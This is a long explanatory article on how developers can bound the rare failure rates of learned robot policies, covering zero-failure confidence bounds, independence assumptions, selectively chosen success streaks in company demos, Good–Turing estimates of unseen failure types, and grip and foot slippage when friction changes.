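# Rare failures of learned robots that physical testing cannot rule out, and the statistical assumptions used to reason about them

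## Learned robots, rare failures and the two assumptions behind a test result

A learned robot's movements come from training on examples instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers have taught such robots to fold clothes, make coffee and assemble objects, and hope to use them in homes, offices and shops. Someone first has to find out how often the robots fail, usually by running them on a task tens of times, or more rarely thousands, and counting the failures. This works well enough for a fault that occurs once in ten attempts, but one that occurs once in 10,000 will probably not appear during the test. A fleet that makes 5,000 attempts a day will then produce that fault every two days on average.

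The *test budget* is the number of trials or hours of testing that a developer can run, and a *tail failure* is a failure too rare to expect within that budget. Developers still have to make some claim about tail failures before they release a robot. Most of these claims assume both that the trials did not affect one another and that the robot's use after release will resemble the test.

### What a learned policy is

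A robot's *policy* is the program that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. It runs in a loop. A camera takes an image, sensors in the joints measure the arm's position, the policy computes where the arm should go next, a simpler controller drives the motors there, and the loop repeats. Many policies compute a short sequence of movements at once, and the robot carries out the first few before it takes new readings. A mobile robot uses the same loop, but its policy computes wheel speeds or footsteps instead of arm movements.

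A learned policy computes the robot's actions with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Typically, human operators repeatedly steer the robot through the task by remote control, and training adjusts the parameters until the network's output resembles what the operators did. A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on robot data.

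An engineer who inspects a hand-written controller can find the line that stops the arm when the measured force passes a limit, and can ask what happens if the force sensor breaks. A neural network has no such line to inspect, because its code does the same arithmetic for a dry cup as for a greasy one, and the difference in behaviour depends on millions of parameters that nobody chose individually. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reports that VLA policies remain highly sensitive to changes in the shape, position and look of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and incidental features of the scene. Designers may find some of the resulting failures difficult or impossible to foresee. They also cannot easily tell whether the training examples near a given scene were dense enough to support reliable behaviour, and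 a shift too small for a person to notice may be enough to cause a failure. Errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong movement changes the next image, and the policy may then be working from a view that no demonstration contained.

Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing, but only for some robots. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that formal methods can certify some learned controllers, but only under strict limits on the complexity of the policy and of the model of its surroundings. A VLA policy in a home kitchen is well outside those limits, so we have to test it from the outside and use statistics to interpret the results.

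### A dropped cup and a struck person

"Failure" can mean failing at a task or causing harm, and these differ greatly in severity. A robot can also do one without the other. An arm that freezes while moving a cup has failed at its task without hurting anyone, and a robot that strikes a person may still put the cup on the shelf. The rate of task failure therefore can't be used as the rate of harm, or vice versa. The acceptable rates differ too. A café might tolerate a robot that drops one cup in a hundred, but no one would accept a robot that hits customers that often.

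Evaluators can record both task success and unsafe behavior from the same trials if they plan to beforehand. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends a written rubric for each task. Its rubric for a pancake-flipping robot scores overall success separately from whether the robot collided with anything. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Physical AI*, draw a related distinction between reaching a goal and respecting a constraint, such as a limit on grip force or on speed near a sink. They call a condition that may cause harm a hazard, so a wet floor is a hazard even if the robot doesn't slip on it.

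Even the more ordinary kind of failure needs to be defined in advance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hover with the empty cup for a few seconds, set it down and tip it over. Two scored the attempt as a failure and the third as a success.

### Trials, failure rates and bounds

A *trial* is one attempt at a task, from reset to success or failure. Before it starts, somebody puts the objects, the robot and the camera in their starting positions. These positions and the lighting make up the initial conditions. A trial counts once even if it involves a thousand movements. The rules must specify how long the robot may take and whether it may try again after a missed grasp, since, as Gao and colleagues note, 90% success with retries differs from 90% success at the first attempt. In deployment, the same unit is usually called an episode,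 such as one delivery or one cup put away.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in the failure under study. Two attempts at the same task can end differently. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, write that this can happen because the surroundings vary from one start to the next and because many policies choose their actions partly at random. Each trial is then like the toss of a weighted coin, and statisticians call it a Bernoulli trial. Nobody observes the failure rate directly. A robot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will get through 100 trials without a failure about 99 times out of 100, and its record will then look the same as that of a robot that never fails.

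Testers therefore use a *confidence bound*. The rule for calculating an upper 95% bound on a failure rate would, if the whole test were repeated many times, give a figure at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% describes how the rule performs over many tests. The bound from any one test may still be below the true rate, and a test that produces such a bound looks much like any other. When no trial fails, the result is a *zero-failure bound*, which at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

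Vincent and colleagues distinguish a bound's confidence from its tightness, which is how close the bound tends to be to the true value. The claim that a robot fails in at most 100% of trials is always correct but useless. To increase confidence without losing tightness, a tester has to run more trials.

### Independence and identical distribution

These bounds assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability of failure. Statisticians usually shorten these two conditions to "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed".

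*Independence* means that the outcome of one trial does not change the probabilities for any other. Suppose a rubber pad on the gripper tears during trial 12 and nobody notices. If trials 13 to 40 then fail, they all fail because of the tear. The same problem arises when nobody resets the scene between trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, starts each job from the state in which earlier jobs left the factory. It warns that counting these jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and recommends counting whole runs instead or modelling the dependence among jobs.

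Testers can also invalidate the calculation without changing the robot. If a team keeps running trials until it has seen enough successes, the number of trials depends on the results, and an ordinary bound no longer applies. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing initial conditions before testing begins.

*Identical distribution* means that every trial uses the same policy, under conditions drawn from the same mix. Their example of a violation is a test that runs into sunset, so the later trials take place in different light from the earlier ones. A software update halfway through the test would also violate the assumption.

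Trials can differ from one another and still meet the condition. Snyder and colleagues explain that if the mix is half changed objects and half changed lighting, independent random draws might give 55 trials of one and 45 of the other. Fixing the split at 50 and 50 departs slightly from the assumption, but they consider the effect negligible when there are few kinds of test condition and many trials. They also describe the extreme case in which every trial starts from the same arrangement. Such trials can satisfy both assumptions, but the bound then covers only that arrangement.

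Trials that match one another justify a bound for the test conditions. As this last case shows, applying that bound to next year's deliveries also requires that deployment draw on the same mix of conditions, with the same policy. A tester can do much to meet the first requirement by planning carefully, but the second concerns places the robot has not yet been.

### Exposure times conditional failure rate

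To reason about that mix, it helps to split the failure rate by condition. Let the *exposure rate*, *w*, be the share of episodes in which a condition occurs, and let the *conditional failure rate*, *r*, be the failure rate given that the condition is present. If the conditions do not overlap and between them cover every episode, then

overall failure rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Software engineers have long used this kind of average, and they call the set of exposure rates the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for systems built from language models. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) replaces the sum with an integral over all possible inputs for image classifiers.

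Suppose a delivery robot meets a wet floor in 1 episode out of 1,000 and fails in 30% of those. Wet floors then contribute 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 3 failures per 10,000 episodes. If the robot also fails on dry floors once in 10,000 episodes, the total is about 4 per 10,000, and three quarters of it comes from a condition that rarely occurs. Eliminating every dry-floor failure would still leave 3 failures per 10,000 episodes.

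Suppose the developer runs 200 trials with wet floors occurring at their natural frequency. The chance that none of the trials includes a wet floor is about 82%. If none does, a clean record contains no information about the 30% failure rate on wet floors. A fault that occurs at random in 0.03% of all episodes, whatever the floor, would add the same 3 failures per 10,000 to the total. The two faults need different tests, because a tester can pour water on a floor but has no comparable way to trigger the random fault.

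Both factors are uncertain, even exposure, which looks like a simple count. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate exposure as an interval. If a condition appears *m* times in a log of *M* episodes, its estimated share runs from *m*/(*s* + *M*) to (*m* + *s*)/(*s* + *M*), where *s* is the weight, in episodes, that the assessor gives to prior opinion. One wet floor in a log of 1,000 episodes, with *s* set to 2, gives an exposure rate between about 1 and 3 in 1,000. If the robot fails on 30% of wet floors, they contribute between about 3 and 9 failures per 10,000 episodes.

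Tunctürk and colleagues ask for conditions within which the cases are comparable in difficulty. "Wet floor" may be too coarse a condition if it covers both damp patches and puddles of oil and water, because the failure rate on wet floors would then change with the proportion of puddles.

### Contact, sensing and people

Tail failures of this kind arise in physical contact, sensing and the behaviour of people. Ordinary good practice makes all of them less likely to appear in tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise evaluators to reduce unintended variation between trials, to line up objects with marks or image overlays, and to compare policies within one session so that the lighting stays the same. This is sound advice for finding out which of two policies is better, but it also removes much of the unusual variation that a deployed robot will meet.

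Contact failures come from changes in friction, weight or stiffness, as when a wheel rolls onto a wet floor or a gripper grasps a greasy handle. A camera image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, so the robot may get no warning before contact. Such conditions are rare in tests partly because evaluators reuse the same clean objects, and partly because spilling oil slows every reset and may damage the equipment.

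Causes of sensing failures include a smeared lens, low sun, a camera knocked out of alignment and delayed images. Laboratories clean and calibrate their sensors. Dirt and wear also have little time to build up during a test that lasts a few days, whereas a warehouse robot may run for months between inspections.

People interfere by reaching into the workspace, moving an object just as the gripper closes, or stepping in front of a moving base. During a test, the people nearby are usually evaluators, who, unlike children or hurried customers, know roughly where the arm will go and stay out of its way. Testers cannot make up for this difference by sending volunteers into the arm's path, because they would be measuring how often the volunteers get injured.

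## How many trials a failure bound needs and how many robots get

Suppose a robot completes 100 trials without a failure. Its failure rate is very unlikely to be 5%, because a robot with that rate would complete 100 trials without a failure only about 0.6% of the time. A rate of 1% is harder to rule out, since a robot with that rate would do so 37% of the time. The zero-failure bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures is exactly 5%, and at any higher rate that chance is smaller.

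### Deriving the bound

If trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 trials, the bound is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. This approximation is cautious because it is higher than the exact bound. With 10 trials, it gives 30% instead of 25.9%.

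A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6 and needs about 50% more trials. But ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

Some tests do produce failures. With *k* of them in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. When *n* is large and *p* is small, the solution is again a constant divided by *n*. The constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three, 9.2 for four and 10.5 for five. One failure therefore raises the number of trials needed for a given bound by 58%.

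The table converts these formulas into robot time, allowing two minutes for each trial and its reset.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, none failing | Robot time | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 hour | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 11.4 years | about 4.7 million |

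A thousand hours is six weeks of running day and night, or half a year of ordinary working weeks. A company with 100 identical robots could also finish the million trials in six weeks, but it would still pay for 100,000 robot-hours, and probably for people to stand beside the robots. Gao and colleagues point out that people often have to supervise and reset real attempts, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

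These figures understate the difficulty, because they assume that the robot passes. The test is designed so that a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. A robot that fails once in 20,000 still passes only 22% of the time. At one failure in 100,000 the chance rises to 74%, and to pass 95% of the time the robot would have to fail less than once in about 580,000. A developer who plans a zero-failure test for some rate therefore needs a robot whose failure rate is far below it, or the budget for a longer test that allows a few failures.

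### What robots get

Most published tests have trial counts near the top of the table. Snyder and colleagues report that evaluations of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If no trial failed, 10 trials would give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and 60 would give 4.9%. A robot with a failure rate of 4% would still have about a 9% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure.

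Some academic tests are larger, but researchers usually divide the trials among many questions. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. If a single policy had completed all 1,800 real trials on one task without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.17%. But the institute compared a general model with single-task specialists on a range of tasks, so each combination of policy and task got only a fraction of the trials.

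Companies have run single tasks for much longer. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics had a pair of robot arms fold napkins for 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025) describes this as an internal test in which the arms folded more than 700 napkins with over 99.4% accuracy and no human intervention. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, gives the same numbers, but Rivière and Denain put the count at more than 850. Both counts give nearly the same bound. A success rate above 99.4% on 700 napkins allows at most four failures, which gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the failure rate, and five failures on 850 would give 1.2%. At 700 napkins a day, each took about two minutes, the same pace as in the table.

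The run also gives a bound on how often a person has to step in. This never happened, so the upper limit is 0.43% with 700 napkins. Both bounds come from the same day of folding, so a quoted bound is ambiguous unless the event is named. Allinson reports that Dyna's earlier models typically lost stability after an hour or two and then needed a person to correct them, so the absence of interventions was probably the more important result for the company.

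Quality is a third possible criterion, and models with the same success rate can differ widely on it. A Dyna press release of August 2026, carried by The Winchester Sun, compares DYNA-1 with its successor, DYNA-2. Both models reached a task success rate of 99.9% in the company's evaluations, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. In a deployment at a customer's site for which neither model had specific training, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's, a difference that a bound on incomplete folds would have almost entirely missed.

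In April 2026, another start-up, Generalist AI, announced its robot model GEN-1. The announcement, *GEN-1*, lists streaks of 86 T-shirts folded, 100 phones packed, 200 boxes folded, more than 200 robot vacuum cleaners serviced and 1,800 blocks packed. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats these figures and attributes them to the company. If every streak were a complete test with no failures, the bounds would range from 3.4% for the T-shirts to 0.17% for the blocks.

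However, Generalist counts each streak "without intervention" and reports a 99% success rate for the boxes, phones and vacuum cleaners. A robot with that success rate would have about a 1 in 70 million chance of completing 1,800 trials in a row. Either GEN-1 packs blocks far more reliably than it does those three tasks, or the streak includes blocks that it fumbled before carrying on. Generalist says that some tasks would need success rates above 99% to be useful.

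The longest run took place in May 2026, when Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, livestreamed its machines picking up parcels and placing them on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports 28,000 parcels in the first 24 hours. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* gives a later total in its title, and Blu Radio's *Robot humanoide trabajó ocho días seguidos clasificando paquetes* gives a final total of 250,000 in 200 hours. These counts agree, at about 1,250 parcels an hour over the two longer periods.

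Accounts of the failures differ. TechRepublic quotes Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, as saying the robots had run for more than 24 hours "without failure". techAU's reporter saw the robots misjudge grips and drop plastic bags. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed to parcels placed with the barcode facing the wrong way and to one knocked off the belt. Adcock's claim fits these observations only if "failure" means something that stops the operation.

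On that definition, 250,000 parcels with no stoppage give a bound of one stoppage in 83,000 parcels. Dividing 3 by the 200 hours gives the same bound per hour, at most one stoppage every 67 hours. Neither figure covers misplaced parcels. Robots that misplaced one parcel in 100 would have made 2,500 mistakes during the run without interrupting it. An evaluator could bound the rate of misplaced parcels by counting them in the recording.

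| Run | Event counted as failure | Trials | Failures | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short research test | Task not completed | 10 | 0 (assumed) | 26% |
| Long research test | Task not completed | 60 | 0 (assumed) | 4.9% |
| Dyna-1, napkins | Fold not successful | 700 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Dyna-1, napkins | Human intervention | 700 | 0 | 0.43% |
| GEN-1, T-shirts | Human intervention | 86 | 0 | 3.4% |
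| GEN-1, phones | Human intervention | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| GEN-1, boxes | Human intervention | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| GEN-1, blocks | Human intervention | 1,800 | 0 | 0.17% |
| Figure, parcels | Operation stops | 250,000 | 0 | 0.0012% |

All of these bounds assume that trials are independent and identically distributed, but there are reasons to doubt that the companies' runs met this assumption. Figure's conveyor, for example, repeatedly carried the same parcels back to the robots, so the run contained far fewer than 250,000 different parcels.

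Commercial use produces more trials than any of these tests except Figure's. Rivière and Denain report that a Dyna robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of them were of acceptable quality. About 2,000 towels were below standard, enough to estimate that failure rate closely. If a more serious event, such as the arms striking a worker, never happened, the bound on its rate would be 1.5 in 100,000 towels. That bound would hold only if someone had watched for such events and recorded them, and the acceptance rate is no evidence that anyone did.

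Rivière and Denain consider warehouse picking the clearest commercial success in manipulation. Roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. That can be good enough for business, particularly when a robot calls for help with items it cannot handle, as Amazon's Vulcan arm does. But these failure rates are still roughly 10 to 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

### Chosen streaks and stopping rules

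A run of trials without failure can justify the zero-failure bound even if nobody fixed its length beforehand. The count has to begin at a trial chosen in advance and end no later than the first failure. A robot with failure rate *p* then succeeds in the first *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, regardless of when the team planned to stop. TechRepublic reports that Figure originally aimed for eight hours and kept going after a day with "zero failures". That extension does not by itself invalidate a bound on stoppages, because the failure-free record covered the run from its start.

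The bound fails if someone picks the streak out of a longer record. A robot that fails once in 100 trials on average has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure from a fixed starting point, which would appear to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. But if the team runs 1,000 trials and then looks for the longest stretch without a failure, the chance of finding one of at least 299 trials is about 37%. With 10,000 trials, it is over 99%. A company with enough recordings could therefore make almost any robot look more reliable than it is without altering any results.

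GEN-1's announcement omits the total number of attempts behind each streak and the rule for where it began. A robot with a 99% success rate needs about 650 trials on average to produce 200 successes in a row, so the box-folding streak is unremarkable if Generalist chose it from several days of work. If the company instead announced the starting point in advance and then got 200 in a row, the streak is good evidence of a low failure rate. The 1.5% bound in the table applies only in the second case, and readers cannot tell which case occurred.

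Selection among whole runs has the same effect. If a team starts again after every failure and publishes only the attempt that reaches its target, that attempt may be a misleading success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being one, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The same thing can happen across an industry when companies whose robots fail early don't publicize those runs. Livestreams help a little because the audience sees the run start and would see it end early.

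When a test allows failures, extending it after each failure raises the chance of wrongly approving the robot. Suppose a team wants to show that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 100. It plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, but one fails, so it continues to 473 trials, where one failure is allowed. After a second failure, it continues to 628, where two are allowed. If the team commits to just one of these tests, it has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a robot whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100. If it moves from one test to the next, that chance rises to about 9%, and further extensions would raise it more.

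Statisticians can design tests that remain valid when the team checks the results after every trial. Snyder and colleagues present one, called N-SCORE, for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the score is multiplied by

1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 set from the earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team may therefore stop as soon as it passes 20. In their experiments, this approach needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number.

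Savings of that size depend on the policies giving different results fairly often. For a tail failure, nearly every pair of trials consists of two successes, so the difference is 0 and the score doesn't change. When the old policy fails and the new one succeeds, the score can at most double, so it takes at least five such pairs to pass 20. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 trials, five failures take about 5,000 trials with each policy. Partial credit, another of the method's advantages, doesn't help either if the robot usually does the task perfectly and occasionally fails badly.

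### Road deaths and flight software

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars, with miles in place of trials. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause deaths at no more than this rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before public use by test driving alone.

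Fewer miles are needed to bound the rate of more frequent events. With about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives under 4 million miles, which a test fleet can manage. Injuries may provide useful evidence long before deaths do, but a car that avoids minor collisions does not necessarily avoid fatal ones in the same proportion. For the same reason, how often a kitchen robot drops cups is poor evidence of how often it will hit people.

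Unlike a test fleet, a commercial service can eventually drive the required distance. A fleet that drove 2 million miles a week would cover 275 million in about two years and eight months. If one death occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles. By then, the public would already have been exposed to the risk the test was meant to measure, and the company would probably have changed the software several times.

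Robots in kitchens and shops are in some ways easier to test than cars, because a trial takes two minutes and the tester can often repeat it indoors without endangering anyone. But carmakers have a human benchmark, because road authorities have long counted deaths and miles. A developer of kitchen robots has to choose an acceptable rate for each kind of failure before calculating how many trials to run.

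The most demanding targets come from aviation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Three billion hours of failure-free testing would take a single system about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument at about the same time. Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether any other kind of evidence could make up for the shortfall in testing.

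They described what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor begins with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and so treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one half. After a long run without failures, the chance of another run of the same length is therefore about even, and the chance of one ten times as long is much lower. Suppose a robot has completed 30,000 trials without failing, enough for the fourth row of the first table. A fleet of these robots making 5,000 attempts a day would have an even chance of getting through its first six days without a failure, and a chance of less than 2% of getting through its first year.

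Littlewood and Strigini accepted that assessors seldom begin in such ignorance, and that someone who already has good reason to think a system is reliable will get better odds from the same test. They also considered where those reasons might come from. Finding and fixing faults during testing improves a system, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Experience with earlier systems, redundant designs and mathematical proof can each add some confidence. They thought none of these could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours, and that engineers who cannot validate such a claim should design the wider system not to depend on it.

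For most robot tasks, physical testing can still establish an acceptable failure rate. A well-funded test could show that a robot drops fewer than 1 in 10,000 cups, and a small company could show that it drops fewer than 1 in 1,000. The limits of testing matter most when a failure can kill someone, as with a heavy mobile robot in a crowded shop. If such a robot makes a million trips a year, one death per million trips would be far too many, and ruling out even that rate takes 3 million trials without a death.

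### Failure types that have not appeared

A zero-failure bound covers the combined rate of all failure types, including those nobody has thought of, because each trial is recorded only as a failure or a success. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can state that failures of all types together occur at most about once in 1,000 trials. This is a considerable strength for testing learned policies, since designers often cannot predict how these policies will fail.

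The bound applies only to the total failure rate, however that rate is divided among faults. A single fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 trials gives the same total, and the same chance of a test with no failures, as 1,000 different faults that each occur in 1 in a million. The bound also counts a spilled drink and a broken wrist equally, so a developer who cares about a particular outcome needs a separate bound for it.

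The number of failure types matters most when the developer starts to repair them. Suppose a robot fails in 3 of every 1,000 trials, always because it grasps a cup by the rim. Fixing that fault eliminates all the failures. Now suppose the same overall rate comes from 300 separate faults, each occurring in 1 of every 100,000 trials. A test of 1,000 trials will typically reveal about three of them, each once. Fixing those three addresses every failure seen in the test but eliminates only 1% of the robot's failures.

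I. J. Good published a way of distinguishing these cases in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the number of types seen exactly once. Let *N*₁ be that number in a test of *n* trials. Then

estimated rate of unseen types = *N*₁ / *n*

A failure type with rate *p* has probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in *n* trials. Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected combined rate of the types that never appeared is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost the same when each *p* is small, so *N*₁/*n* estimates their combined rate. In the example with 300 faults, three types seen once in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 0.3%, close to the true remaining rate of 0.297%. In the example with one fault,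 the test would usually show the same type several times, and the estimate would be zero.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 trials, a robot has 12 failures of seven types. It drops a cup four times, knocks over a jug three times, and fails in five other ways once each. The Good–Turing estimate divides the five types seen once by the 1,000 trials, so about 0.5% of future trials would show a failure of a type not seen in the test. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five types, and the true value could plausibly be half as large or nearly twice as large.

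The overall failure rate in this test is 1.2%. The estimate suggests that about 0.5%, or one failure in 200 trials, will remain even if the developer fixes all seven recorded types. A fleet that makes 5,000 attempts a day would then have about 25 failures a day of types that nobody saw during testing. Fixing the dropped cups and the jugs probably accounts for most of the improvement, and the five repairs for types seen once reduce the failure rate by much less than those types' share of the recorded failures implies.

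The zero-failure bound is valid only for a group of failures defined before the test, so it does not apply to the combined rate of unseen types. None of the 1,000 trials showed an unseen type, so applying the bound would give a limit of 0.3%, which is lower than the Good–Turing estimate. But the analyst decided which types to call unseen by looking at the results, much like a company that picks its longest streak from a recording. An evaluator who wrote down "any contact with a person" in advance, and then saw none in 1,000 trials, may claim a bound of 0.3% for that group, however many unforeseen ways of touching a person it includes.

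Good–Turing estimates also depend on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If the four dropped cups count as four types, because one was wet, one was hot, one was full and one had no handle, *N*₁ rises from five to nine and the estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. If the evaluator merges all failures into "dropped something" and "hit something", the estimate may fall to zero. A useful classification groups failures that a single repair would remove, and the evaluator has to choose the categories before counting.

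It is also hard to be sure that repairing a learned policy removes only the intended fault. Developers usually collect demonstrations of the situation that went wrong and retrain the network, which changes parameters that affect every other situation too. Retraining may fix several unseen types of failure if they share a cause with the known ones, and it may introduce new ones. Because the 1,000 trials were run on the old policy, the developer would have to run another 2,995 without a failure to show that the new policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

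## Failures when friction and contact change

The calculations so far treat a failure as a random event with a fixed probability, but slipping is often more predictable. A robot drops an object on nearly every attempt when friction is below a certain level, and almost never when friction is above it.

### How hard a gripper has to squeeze

Suppose a gripper holds an object of mass *m* between two upright fingers, each pressing with force *N*. Friction at each finger can carry at most *μN*, where the coefficient of friction *μ* depends on the two surfaces in contact and is lower if they are greasy. The object weighs *mg*, with *g* = 9.81 m/s². The fingers hold it if 2*μN* is at least *mg*, so

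*N* ≥ *mg* / (2*μ*)

A 0.5 kg object needs 4.9 N from each finger when dry (*μ* = 0.5) and 12.3 N when greasy (*μ* = 0.2). A policy that learned from demonstrations with dry objects might settle on 8 N, which would hold every dry object but drop every greasy one. At 8 N, the object slips if *μ* is below 0.31, or below 0.37 if the arm is accelerating upwards at 2 m/s².

After 3,000 trials at *μ* = 0.5 without a drop, the zero-failure bound is 0.1%. That figure is correct for dry objects, but more trials on them would not reveal the threshold, because 8 N is enough every time. If one object in 200 is greasy in deployment, the exposure rate is 0.005 and the conditional failure rate is 1. The robot then drops 50 objects in 10,000, five times the bound.

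The threshold is somewhat less sharp in real grasps. If the squeeze varies between 7 and 9 N, the robot will drop some objects with friction coefficients between 0.27 and 0.35 and hold others. Trials at 0.5 are still well above that range.

A tester who recorded the grip force and measured the friction could calculate the threshold after a few grasps, without seeing a failure. Greasing the handle would probably cause a drop on the first attempt. Such contact failures are therefore easy to find once somebody thinks of the right surface, but it is harder to know which surfaces the robot will meet and how often.

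### A foot on a slippery floor

A walking robot's foot presses down on the floor and pushes backwards to move the body forward. The foot holds as long as the backward push stays below the downward force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. The directions of force that keep the foot from slipping form a cone around the vertical, called the friction cone. Long strides, hard braking and sharp turns tilt the force towards the edge of this cone. A gait that works on dry concrete may therefore slip at every step on wet tiles, where the cone is narrower. A gripper can squeeze harder to stop an object slipping, but a walking robot cannot press down with more than its own weight for long, so it has to take gentler steps.

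The measured friction coefficient can be a poor guide to when a robot will fall. Dettmar and Roennau (2026), in *Walking on Roofs*, tested the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on common German roof tiles. They used a robot arm to press one of the Go2's rubber feet onto a tile with 60 N of force and drag it ten times. The mean coefficient on flat parts of the tile was 1.14, which implies that the foot could hold on a slope of about 49°, but the walking robot fell frequently at 25°.

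Dettmar and Roennau attribute the gap partly to the robot's weight shifting to its rear legs on a slope, which leaves the front feet with less grip. The controller also pushed off as it would on level ground. The feet slipped abruptly, so the robot had little time to react.

### Moisture, wear and payload

Water, oil and soap can change friction within a second, and a collision can damage a joint just as suddenly. The payload can also change from one grasp to the next. A squeeze of 8 N at *μ* = 0.5 holds up to 0.82 kg, so a robot that safely lifts a half-empty jug with that force may drop a full one.

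Dust and worn gripper pads usually change friction over weeks or months. Joint wear and ageing lubricant also act gradually, but they affect the arm's movement rather than its grip on the object. The same command from the policy then moves the arm less far or more slowly.

Gradual wear can cause failures that begin suddenly. Suppose the pads start at *μ* = 0.5 and lose 0.01 every 10,000 grasps. The robot that squeezes with 8 N completes about 190,000 grasps of 0.5 kg objects without a drop, which gives a zero-failure bound of 1.6 failures per 100,000 grasps. Soon afterwards it drops nearly every such object, because every grasp now uses the same worn pads.

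### Physical tests on changed surfaces

Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026), in *SAFE*, came close to reproducing the grasp calculation with real objects. They set a gripper's motor to a low fixed current, which gave a light squeeze. The gripper lifted a 277 g water bottle in all four attempts and a 547 g one in none of four. If weight made no difference, the chance that all four failures would involve the heavier bottle would be 1 in 70.

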